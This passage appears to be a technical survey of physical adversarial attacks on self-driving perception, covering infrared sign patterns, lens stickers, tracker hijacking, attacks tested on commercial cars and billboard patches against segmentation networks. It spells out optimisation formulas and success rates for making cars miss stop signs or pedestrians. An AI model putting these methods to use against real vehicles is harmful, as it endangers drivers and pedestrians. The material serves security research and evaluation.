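To predict the tint, Zimmer and colleagues photographed signs with and without the lamp and fitted this formula:

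IR<sub>c</sub> = VIS<sub>c</sub> + ρ<sub>c</sub>·VIS<sub>r</sub>

VIS<sub>c</sub> is the ordinary brightness of colour channel c (red, green or blue), VIS<sub>r</sub> is that of the red channel, and IR<sub>c</sub> is the brightness of channel c with the lamp on. The factor ρ<sub>c</sub> is largest for red and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. For example, a ρ of 0.8 for red in dim light would raise a red value of 100 to 180, while a ρ of 0.1 in bright light would raise it only to 110.

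The attacker needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradient. The search places squares at random, then repeatedly moves some of them and queries the classifier. It keeps the new arrangement if the loss falls and otherwise restores the old one. It moves many squares at first and fewer later. At 10 lux, the search took an average of 68 queries and caused the classifier to mislabel 95% of German traffic signs in image files.

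The search accounts for only part of that success, since an attacker who will accept any error can often cause one with randomly placed squares of light. In a related test, a single random arrangement of squares fooled the same classifier on 45% of signs, compared with 91% after a search. Random squares also hid 67% of signs from the detector YOLOv8, and the search raised this to 98%.

A chosen error is harder, particularly in brighter surroundings. The table gives success rates on image files with simulated infrared light:

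| Ambient light | Stop sign classified as a chosen speed limit | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 73% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 69% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 57% | 99% |
| 4,000 lux | 15% | 95% |
| 5,000 lux | 1% | 85% |

Zimmer and colleagues placed the lamp 2 metres from a sign and tested ten patterns for each kind of attack, at an average of 1,000 lux. With a stationary camera, every pattern worked indoors, and 80% to 100% worked in a car park. The classifier still labelled the sign correctly under an infrared spot without a pattern, so the pattern of squares mattered. When they drove towards the sign from 30 metres away at 30 km/h, the classifier labelled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit in 84.5% of cropped frames, and the hiding attack worked in 85.7%.

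The physical results look better than the simulated ones partly because Zimmer and colleagues picked only one pair of signs for each targeted attack and allowed the search up to 2,500 queries, compared with 1,000 in the main digital tests. Attacks meant to make one speed limit sign read as the highest limit succeeded 100% of the time at most camera positions, but success fell to 50% at 5 metres when the camera was farther to the side. Headlights had no significant effect, since regulations limit how much of their light may fall at the height of a sign.

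A 12-watt lamp produced clearly visible patterns in surroundings of up to 1,100 lux, while a 5-watt lamp worked only up to 300 lux. The attack is therefore a threat at night, at dusk and perhaps under heavy cloud, but these tests give no evidence that it would work in sunshine. At 120 lux, on image files of stop signs, it matched SLAP's results with a smaller device and light invisible to passers-by.

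### Changing the camera

Li and colleagues' lens stickers affect every picture the camera takes, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the objects in view. The lens is too close to be in focus, and a small opaque dot on it becomes a large translucent blur in the picture. This rules out fine patterns. The new value of a pixel is

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·γ, with α = α<sub>max</sub>·exp(−d<sup>β</sup>)

where x is the pixel's original value, γ the colour of the dot and α the dot's opacity at that pixel. The opacity is α<sub>max</sub> at the dot's centre. The quantity d is the squared distance from the centre divided by the squared radius of the dot, and β sets how sharply the edge fades. Suppose that α<sub>max</sub> is 0.3, β is 1, the dot's brightness is 0.2 and the scene's is 0.8. At the centre, the pixel drops to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. One radius away, α is about 0.11 and the pixel drops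 only to 0.73.

Li and colleagues limited the search to dots they could print. They photographed the same scene with and without each of 50 printed dots, and adjusted the formula until it reproduced the photographs. They then fixed the size, opacity and edge of the dots at the fitted values. The search varied only the positions and colours of up to ten dots, with ten colours available. It tried every position and colour for one dot at a time, kept the best, and then fine-tuned the positions with gradients.

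Each sticker is designed to make a classifier mistake one class for another, such as a computer keyboard for a mouse. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label 52% of the time and the correct one 27% of the time on video taken through real stickers, across five pairs of classes. Simulated dots added to image files cut the classifier's accuracy on street signs from 64% to 18%. The effects are sizeable for such faint marks, but this is a white-box attack on a classifier, and the attacker has to reach the camera without the owner noticing.

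*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes an attack that projects light patterns into a camera from a distance. Stray reflections between the lenses produce ghost images, which, together with the camera's automatic exposure, can create false objects or alter real ones.

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which describes an attack with tape, at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference. The attacker puts a specific tape over a car's camera or its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). Like the lens sticker, the attack requires physical contact, though both sensors are within reach from outside the car.

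Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) combined a printed patch with sound in *TPatch*. Some cameras have a stabiliser that detects shaking with motion sensors and compensates for it. Sound at the right frequency makes those sensors register movement when the camera is still, and the stabiliser's correction then blurs the picture. Zhu and colleagues optimised the patch so that the model behaves normally when the picture is sharp and makes a chosen error when this particular blur is present. The patch can hide an object, create a false one or change a label. It can stay in place for days without causing errors, and the attacker can trigger it for one passing car if the car's camera has such a stabiliser and the sound reaches it.

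## Tests on complete driving systems and commercial cars, 2019 to 2026

A car may stop at a sign even if its detector misses the sign in most frames. The driving system links detections from successive frames, then plans a path and controls the speed. Zhao and colleagues ran their detectors on recordings, as most earlier researchers had done, so their success rates don't account for these steps.

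### Tracking across missed frames

Detectors make occasional mistakes, so driving systems use a tracker to smooth their output. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design. The tracker keeps a running estimate of each object's position and velocity, called a track. At each new frame, a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts the object's position. The tracker then looks for a detected box that overlaps the prediction and uses it to correct the track.

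The system starts tracking an object only after detecting it in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a matching box. For a camera recording 30 frames a second, the recommended settings are 6 frames (0.2 seconds) for H and 60 frames (2 seconds) for R. At that setting, an attack has to hide an object for 60 consecutive frames to erase one the car is already tracking. Jia and colleagues judged that this required a success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached.

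That threshold is only a rough guide. If each frame were an independent trial, an attack with a 98% success rate would hide the object for 60 frames in a row only 30% of the time. But real misses cluster at particular distances. In Zhao and colleagues' road test at 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked in 72% of frames over an approach of 25 metres. If those frames were consecutive, they would cover 18 metres, or about 65 frames, which is enough to delete a track. If an attack hides a sign from the moment it comes into range, the car never starts tracking it.

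Jia and colleagues also found a way to turn the tracker against the car, which they called tracker hijacking. A patch on a vehicle hides its real box and creates a false one slightly to the side. The attacker looks for the shift δ that solves

maximise M(b + δ, k), subject to M(b + δ, k) ≤ λ and IoU(b + δ, patch) ≥ γ

Here b is the real box, k is the vehicle's track, and M measures how poorly a box matches the track, rising as they overlap less. If M exceeded λ, the system would treat the false box as a different object. The second condition keeps the false box near the patch, where the attack has the most influence.

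If the real box is 100 pixels wide and the false one is 20 pixels to its left, their IoU is 0.67, so the system matches them to the same vehicle and calculates that it is moving left. If the real box stays hidden for another frame or two, the track drifts further, and the real vehicle no longer matches the track when the detector finds it again. The false track can last for 2 seconds, while the real vehicle goes untracked for 0.2 seconds. A parked car might seem to pull out, causing an emergency stop, or the car ahead might seem to leave the lane.

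On 20 driving videos, hijacking succeeded nearly every time when the attack fooled YOLOv3 for three frames in a row. Hiding the vehicle for three frames without creating a false box worked at most 25% of the time. The team picked the clips by hand and edited the patch into each attacked frame separately, whereas a printed patch can't change between frames. They left physical tests to later work.

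### A simulated car and printed signs

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used real signs and a simulated car to test whether hiding attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-sized altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them in nine distance ranges. They then randomly dropped the simulated car's detections to match the measured detection rates. The rest of the driving system included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers.

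One study tested Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 stickers, Zhao and colleagues' stickers and FTE, an attack from 2022, on stop signs. The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in an average of 45% of frames, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and at 15 to 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected the sign bearing Zhao and colleagues' stickers in 90% of frames.

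The frame-level rates also exaggerated the effect of some attacks. YOLOv2 failed to detect the sign altered by RP2 in 71% of frames, but it would also miss an ordinary sign in 66%. At almost every distance beyond 20 metres, it detected neither sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

The lack of violations depended partly on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues tested FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker configurations and two braking strengths. The car always stopped when it braked at 6 metres per second squared, but at 3.4 it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

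Stopping distance explains the difference. It equals v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so the car needs about 20 metres to stop with the stronger braking and 36 metres with the gentler. With gentler braking, the car therefore has to start braking before YOLOv5 reliably detects the altered sign, which it missed in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres but only 12% at 20 to 25 metres.

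Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around this critical range. Earlier attacks simulated the sign at all sizes equally often, although a moving camera does not see it that way. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = L·f/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v while the camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames before the sign reaches size s is

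F = (D₀ − L·f/s)·η/v

and the number of frames at each size is the derivative

dF/ds = η·L·f/(v·s²)

The sign is therefore about 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is about 100 pixels wide. The redesigned attack samples sizes in these proportions. It also ignores distances at which the car can no longer stop and those at which the detector would miss an ordinary sign anyway. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car ran the stop sign:

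| Attack and detector | Speed | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result also required an extra term to smooth the pattern. The attacks generally worked better at higher speeds because the car had to react from further away, where the sign was easier to hide.

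People were easier to hide from the simulated car than stop signs. Xu and colleagues' original T-shirt attack led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version in 82%. For this test, the team pasted the pattern digitally into real videos instead of printing it. The simulator also dropped each detection independently, so it probably produced fewer long streaks of misses than a real detector would. This matters for a tracker that deletes an object after a fixed number of missed frames.

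### Four commercial cars

Carmakers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so researchers have to develop an attack on a surrogate model and test whether it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, reporting that altered signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions. Later tests on commercial cars also used only one model of car each.

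In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models. They did not say which four, but listed five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one, which they called C2, recognised both.

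They chose RP2, Zhao and colleagues' stickers and FTE because these were the hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They generated each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations.

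An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, this meant before the car passed it. The cars showed a speed limit only as they passed the sign, when the limit takes effect. Every car recognised the ordinary signs in all three runs. The table shows how few of the attacks worked:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
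|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues' stickers | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful attacks both targeted C2's stop sign recognition and worked in all three runs. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' stickers with YOLOv5. Neither worked against C2's speed limit recognition. FTE, the attack with the highest published transfer rate, never worked, although its developers had reported success on an unnamed commercial car.

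Part of the gap between the two overall percentages comes from the stricter measure in the car tests, which counted whole drives, while the original papers mostly counted frames in which a research model missed a sign. Even so, an attack's published transfer rate was a poor guide to whether it would fool these cars.

Wang and colleagues tested four cars, each from a different brand. They estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but their evidence supports a much narrower claim about those four cars. They calculated the estimate from the total sales of all five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that every model from a brand behaves like the one they tested.

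The team drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. Three runs per combination could miss an attack that works only some of the time. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The researchers considered this unlikely because the results never varied between runs. More runs would also have exposed the tests to changing light, since testing all the signs on one car already took over two hours.

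### Signs that the car remembers

A car may also keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time. Ordinary tracking usually retains an object for less than three seconds, but these cars retained the sign until they had passed its location, which the researchers called spatial memorisation.

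For a car with this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack only has to work once, for long enough that the car memorises the false sign. Wang and colleagues based two measures of success on this reasoning. Suppose a car can detect a sign from distance d, drives at speed v and must detect the sign for time t to memorise it. It travels v·t metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(v·t) segments in which it could memorise the sign.

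If p<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the attack works in segment j, and the segments are independent, the two success rates are

hiding = ∏<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>

appearing = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)

In practice, researchers measure success over n distance ranges that need not match these segments. Each range then stands for m/n segments, and Wang and colleagues use its average frame-level success rate f<sub>i</sub> as an estimate for each of them. This gives the versions they call SysHA and SysAA:

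SysHA = ∏<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub><sup>m/n</sup>

SysAA = 1 − ∏<sub>i</sub>(1 − f<sub>i</sub>)<sup>m/n</sup>

For example, suppose the approach has five segments and an attack has an 80% chance of working in each. A hiding attack then succeeds in 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, of drives, and an appearing attack succeeds in 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 99.97%. The usual frame-level measure would give both attacks 80%. A hiding attack that always fails in even one segment has an overall success rate of zero.

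The team used these formulas to reassess the attacks with printed stop signs at distances of up to 30 metres. They assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph and averaged over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table compares the average frame-level rate with SysHA, first on the model used to design each attack and then on six other models:

| Attack | Design model, frames | Design model, SysHA | Other models, frames | Other models, SysHA |
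|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' stickers | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's 56.8% has the same problem as its 71% in the 2023 simulation. The two papers report identical rates at each distance, and YOLOv2 could not detect even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, so an ordinary sign would score about 50%. This affects the 6.6% much less, because a range where the attack always succeeds only multiplies the product by 1.

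Treating the segments as independent probably makes hiding look harder than it is. An attack that works at 20 metres in a particular light is more likely to work at 15 metres too, which raises the chance that it will succeed in all the segments. The appearing formula makes appearing look easier than it is, because a pattern that fails in one segment is more likely to fail in the next.

The low speed of the car-park tests also favoured the cars. If a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it in memory, the approach contains about 18 one-second segments at 5 mph but fewer than three at 35 mph. With 80% success per segment, the formula gives a hiding attack a 2% chance of success at 5 mph and 57% at 35 mph. The 6.67% success rate may therefore understate how often the same signs would succeed on a road.

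All six attacks on the car called C1 failed even though it did not keep signs in memory this way, so memory cannot explain all the failures. A likely reason is that the attacks transferred poorly from the surrogate to the car's own model.

Spatial memory also changes which improvements to an attack are worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues had placed one pattern inside another so that their false stop sign would work at more distances. Wang and colleagues added this design to an RP2 appearing attack. The frame-level success rate rose by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked at some point in nearly every approach.

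### False signs made with an image generator

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested appearing attacks on commercial cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, to make posters that a detector takes for traffic signs and people take for street art or advertising. The attack adjusts the generator's starting noise and part of its text input to lower a loss with two parts:

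L = L<sub>s</sub> + λ·L<sub>d</sub>, where L<sub>d</sub> = (1/k)·Σ<sub>i</sub> max(0, T − c<sub>i</sub>)²

L<sub>d</sub> is a sum over the k boxes that best overlap the poster. T is the detection threshold and c<sub>i</sub> is the score box i receives for the chosen sign. With a threshold of 0.5, a box scoring 0.2 adds 0.09 to the sum, while a box scoring 0.7 adds nothing. L<sub>s</sub> uses CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how poorly the picture fits a description such as "with a ghost on it". The description leaves out the features people use to recognise the sign, especially its lettering.

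Without L<sub>d</sub>, the posters fooled the detector in only 0.9% of simulated stop-sign tests. Without L<sub>s</sub>, they still fooled it in 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared, so people could see a stop sign too. The finished posters were less conspicuous than most earlier patterns but still noticeable. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a finished poster contained a real sign, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

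Ma and colleagues printed the posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5, which they had used to make the attack, detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The stop-sign poster worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while the poster for a 5 km/h speed limit worked in over 96% in every condition. In daylight tests on six other detectors, the stop-sign poster had a success rate of 64% on YOLOv4 and at least 81% on the rest.

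They then drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times for each combination of sign and position, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. One car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "children crossing" warning, with an overall success rate of 97%. These results are much stronger evidence that an attack works on commercial cars than the hiding tests provide, but they cover only two cars and two signs on a sunny afternoon. The team also recorded only what appeared on the displays, not whether a car braked.

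In simulated braking tests, a car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs but never for three earlier patterns. The detector recognised one of these, Zhao and colleagues' false sign, only when the car was about 15 metres away. A car can therefore detect a false sign too late to stop for it, so a high SysAA does not guarantee a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Attacks without access to the model

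One way to improve transfer is to optimise a patch on several surrogates at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did this with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Their method, AdvAD, looks for the patch p that

minimises Σ<sub>m</sub> α<sub>m</sub>·L<sub>m</sub>(x, p)

where L<sub>m</sub> is the attack's loss on surrogate m and α<sub>m</sub> is that model's weight. After each step, the method reduces the weights of models with large losses, so that one stubborn detector does not dominate the search. Xu and colleagues had done the opposite with their T-shirt, but the choice made little difference here. Removing the changing weights raised the detectors' mAP by less than half a percentage point.

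SSD provides the fairest test of transfer because it is the only detector in the main comparison that Zhu and colleagues had not used to make the patch. On a standard set of photographs, its mAP was 32.1% with the AdvAD patch, 37.5% with the best earlier patch and 52.1% with a plain white one. The optimised pattern clearly did more than cover part of each object, but its advantage over the best earlier patch was modest. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates in this physical test as high but give only example pictures, with no numbers.

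The alternative is to query the target itself. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, developed PatchBandit for detectors that return boxes and confidence scores. It chooses a position from a grid by estimating how well each kind of place works, while still trying places about which it is uncertain. It then tests M slightly altered copies of the patch there and updates the patch θ by

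θ ← θ + (η/M)·Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub>·ε<sub>i</sub>

Here ε<sub>i</sub> is the random change made to copy i, η is the step size, and r<sub>i</sub> is positive if that copy lowered the detector's score more than average and negative if it lowered it less. Suppose one copy brightens a pixel by 0.1 and has an r of 1, and another darkens it by 0.1 and has an r of −1. Multiplying each change by its r gives 0.1 in both cases, so the update brightens the pixel. This lets the attacker estimate a useful direction without seeing a gradient. If progress stalls, the method enlarges the patch.

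The attack counted as successful if the score of the picture's most confident class fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. In image files, it succeeded on 77.5% of pictures against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The typical patch covered about 8% of the picture for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and under 1% for Faster R-CNN.

The number of queries the attack needs is less clear, because the paper gives a median for YOLOv5 of 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. It also lists an average confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 89.7% when each success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

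The physical test, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues call a pilot, consisted of four photographs of bottles with a patch, taken from 40 to 54 centimetres away. The patch was optimised entirely in simulation, without any queries using printed patches. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair in one photograph and as a television in another. In the other two, it still detected a bottle but drew the box in the wrong place.

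Querying a commercial car would be much slower. In the car-park tests, 42 drives took over two hours, so 1,079 would take more than 50 hours at the same pace. Each drive would also show only whether the sign appeared on the display, whereas PatchBandit needs a confidence score. For now, surrogates are more practical, even though most of the hiding attacks made with them failed on the four cars.

Simulation lets researchers compare far more attacks than they could print. PADetBench, a simulated benchmark, covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. Because every attack is tested with the same scenes, viewpoints and lighting, researchers can see which patterns transfer between detectors and how controlled changes in distance or light affect the results. But the rankings may depend on the renderer. Suryanto and colleagues found that an earlier car camouflage stopped working in a different renderer.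 Detector scores in simulation also don't account for printing errors, the memory of a commercial sign-recognition system or the distance a car needs to brake.

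## Semantic segmentation: from image files to billboards and road surfaces, 2017 to 2026

A car must identify where it can drive and which objects are nearby, and semantic segmentation can do both. Attacks on image files have defeated segmentation models since 2017. Few researchers have tried attacks with printed objects, and those attacks have had modest effects.

### Fooling every pixel of an image file

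Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated segmentation as a large number of separate classifications, one for each pixel. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), first gives every pixel a wrong class to aim for. It pairs the classes at random for each picture, so that all the dog pixels might have to become train pixels. It then minimises

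L = Σ<sub>n∈A</sub> [s<sub>n</sub>(correct) − s<sub>n</sub>(wrong)]

Here s<sub>n</sub>(correct) is the model's score for the correct class at pixel n, s<sub>n</sub>(wrong) is its score for the chosen wrong class, and A is the set of pixels that the model still labels correctly. At each step, the computer finds the gradient of this sum, scales it so that no pixel changes by more than half a brightness level, and adds it to the picture. It then runs the model again to update A, and repeats until A is empty or it has taken 200 steps.

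Dropping the pixels that the attack has already fooled saves computation and keeps the search focused on the remaining ones. Suppose one pixel scores 5 for dog and 3 for train, and another, already fooled, scores 1 for dog and 6 for train. The first adds 2 to the sum that the attack tries to lower. If the second stayed in, it would add −5, and the attack could keep lowering the sum by raising that pixel's train score further, without ever fooling the first.

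On 736 test photographs, DAG cut the mIoU of the FCN-VGG network from 0.655 to 0.041. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled each perturbation's pixels, the mIoU stayed at 0.655, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes, not their size.

DAG also worked on the detector Faster R-CNN, but Xie and colleagues found detection harder to attack than segmentation. The pixels to be classified in segmentation stay the same, whereas altering a picture makes a detector propose new boxes, which it may classify correctly. The researchers therefore had to attack about 3,000 proposals per picture instead of the usual 300.

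DAG computes a separate perturbation for each picture. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues found faint noise patterns that each work on many pictures, described in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017). One kind made the network produce nearly the same segmentation whatever the picture showed. Another removed all the pedestrians from the segmentation and left the rest mostly unchanged. According to Akhtar and Mian, the patterns usually worked on new pictures too. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists another method, GD-UAP, that needs no training data to attack segmentation.

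Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, describe an attack target that removes pedestrians by giving each pedestrian pixel the class of the nearest pixel that belongs to something else. A pedestrian's legs might become road and their head part of a building. This is more plausible than labelling all the pedestrian pixels as road, which would leave person-shaped pieces of road in front of buildings.

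Arnab, Miksik and Torr tested segmentation models with attacks based on the fast gradient sign method in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). According to Akhtar and Mian, the tests showed that many observations about attacks on classifiers do not carry over directly to segmentation.

Rossolini and colleagues question whether any such digital attacks are relevant to cars. They argue that anyone who can edit the picture inside a car's computer could attack the system more effectively in other ways. They also point out that most earlier work tested large, slow networks, whereas a car needs one fast enough to keep up with its camera.

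### Changing labels outside the patch

A patch on a billboard covers only the billboard, but the attacker usually wants the model to mislabel the road or the people nearby. The patch can cause this because the model also uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. A grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or a car, and the surroundings help determine which. The area that can influence a pixel's label is its receptive field, and a patch outside that area has no effect on the label.

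*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) studied how vulnerable this use of context makes a network. Nakka and Salzmann added faint noise to small regions away from the objects they wanted the network to mislabel. The noise barely affected FCN, a relatively simple design. More accurate networks were more sensitive, which suggests that the context that improves their accuracy also makes them easier to attack. However, each perturbation was made for a single image and was too faint to print.

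In an extreme example from *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) altered a 2-by-2-pixel square on a parked car's headlamp, and the network DeepLab v3 changed its labels for 7,461 pixels. The picture came from Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street photographs.

Kontár and Horváth also argue that a patch cannot produce every segmentation an attacker might want. Their proof bounds the number of different outputs by counting the regions in which the network behaves linearly, but a simpler count illustrates the point. A 2 by 2 patch with 256 levels in each of three colours can take 256<sup>12</sup>, or about 10<sup>29</sup>, forms. With 19 classes, there are more ways than that to label 23 pixels, so the patch cannot produce them all. Kontár and Horváth acknowledge that this does not rule out useful attacks, since an attacker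 may need only one particular output.

The patch also complicates the scoring. A patch of 300 by 600 pixels covers 8.6% of a 1024 by 2048 Cityscapes image. The official labels still describe the scene that the patch hides, so whatever label the model gives those pixels is likely to count as an error.

These errors can lower the mIoU by much more than 8.6%, because mIoU weights rare and common classes equally. If a model correctly labels all 10,000 wall pixels in a picture but also labels 10,000 pixels on the patch as wall, the IoU for wall drops from 1 to 0.5, even though the labels outside the patch have not changed.

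The measured effect of a patch depended heavily on whether the pixels it covered were scored. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) pasted 300 by 600 patches of random colours into Cityscapes pictures, and the mIoU of ICNet, a fast segmentation network, fell from 0.78 to 0.60. In a follow-up by largely the same team, Rossolini and colleagues left out the pixels on the patch, and a random patch lowered the mIoU only to 0.75. An optimised patch lowered it to 0.38 in the first paper and 0.43 in the second. Covering part of the picture therefore accounted for nearly half of the optimised patch's apparent effect in the first paper, while the pattern accounted for almost all of it in the second.

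### A loss for the pixels that are still correct

Nesti and colleagues wanted a patch that would make the model mislabel as many of the surrounding pixels as possible, with any wrong label acceptable. The obvious loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over all pixels. A pixel with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. Pixels that are already wrong therefore dominate the average, and the search mainly lowers their probabilities further.

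Nesti and colleagues ignored the pixels on the patch and divided the rest into two groups. L<sub>c</sub> is the total cross-entropy of the pixels that the model still labels correctly, and L<sub>w</sub> is that of the pixels it already mislabels. At each step, the patch changes in the direction

γ·∇L<sub>c</sub>/‖∇L<sub>c</sub>‖ + (1 − γ)·∇L<sub>w</sub>/‖∇L<sub>w</sub>‖

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the patch. Dividing each gradient by its own length prevents the larger one from drowning out the other. The weight γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. If that share is 80%, the correct pixels get a weight of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2. As the patch improves, the emphasis moves towards making existing errors more secure, whereas DAG ignores a pixel as soon as it is wrong.

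The new loss produced stronger patches than cross-entropy, and faster. With EOT, it levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, while cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours. Nesti and colleagues also penalised abrupt colour changes, which they found crucial for patches meant for the real world. They gave the non-printability score a weight of zero, explaining in the supplementary material that they did not find it strictly necessary.

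They optimised patches on 250 Cityscapes pictures and tested them on 500 others. One version always sat at the centre of the picture. For the other, they used EOT, changing the patch's size by up to 20%, moving it by up to half its own width and height, and adding noise. The table gives the mIoU with patches of 300 by 600 pixels:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised with EOT | Optimised for one position |
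|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first three networks are fast enough for driving. PSPNet is slower and uses context from wide areas of the image, and its output collapsed completely. On ICNet and DDRNet, the EOT patches mostly distorted the output nearby. This pattern agrees with Nakka and Salzmann's finding about context, but the four networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

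### The simulated billboard and the printed poster

Next, Nesti and colleagues placed three billboards in a town in the driving simulator CARLA. They retrained the three fast networks on its images and designed patches for each location. In their "scene-specific attack", the attacker chooses a real billboard and works out exactly how it will appear from each position of the car, instead of sampling random positions and sizes.

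The calculation uses the location and orientation of the billboard and the camera. It first converts each point on the billboard into the camera's own coordinates, X metres to the right and Z metres ahead, then finds the point's horizontal position u in the picture:

u = c + f·X/Z

where c is the centre of the picture and f is the focal length in pixels. The vertical position follows in the same way. With f at 1,024, a corner 2 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead appears about 205 pixels to the right of the centre. Doing this for all four corners gives the shape into which the computer must warp the patch.

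The patch was 3.75 metres high and 7.5 metres wide but had only 150 by 300 coloured squares, each 2.5 centimetres across. Nesti and colleagues found that the attack weakened with too many squares, because each covered less than one pixel in the camera image, and with too few, because there were fewer squares to adjust during the search.

They attached the finished patches to the billboards inside the simulator, so that CARLA rendered them with the rest of the scene. These are the mIoU scores:

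| Model and scene | No patch | Random patch | EOT patch | Scene-specific patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
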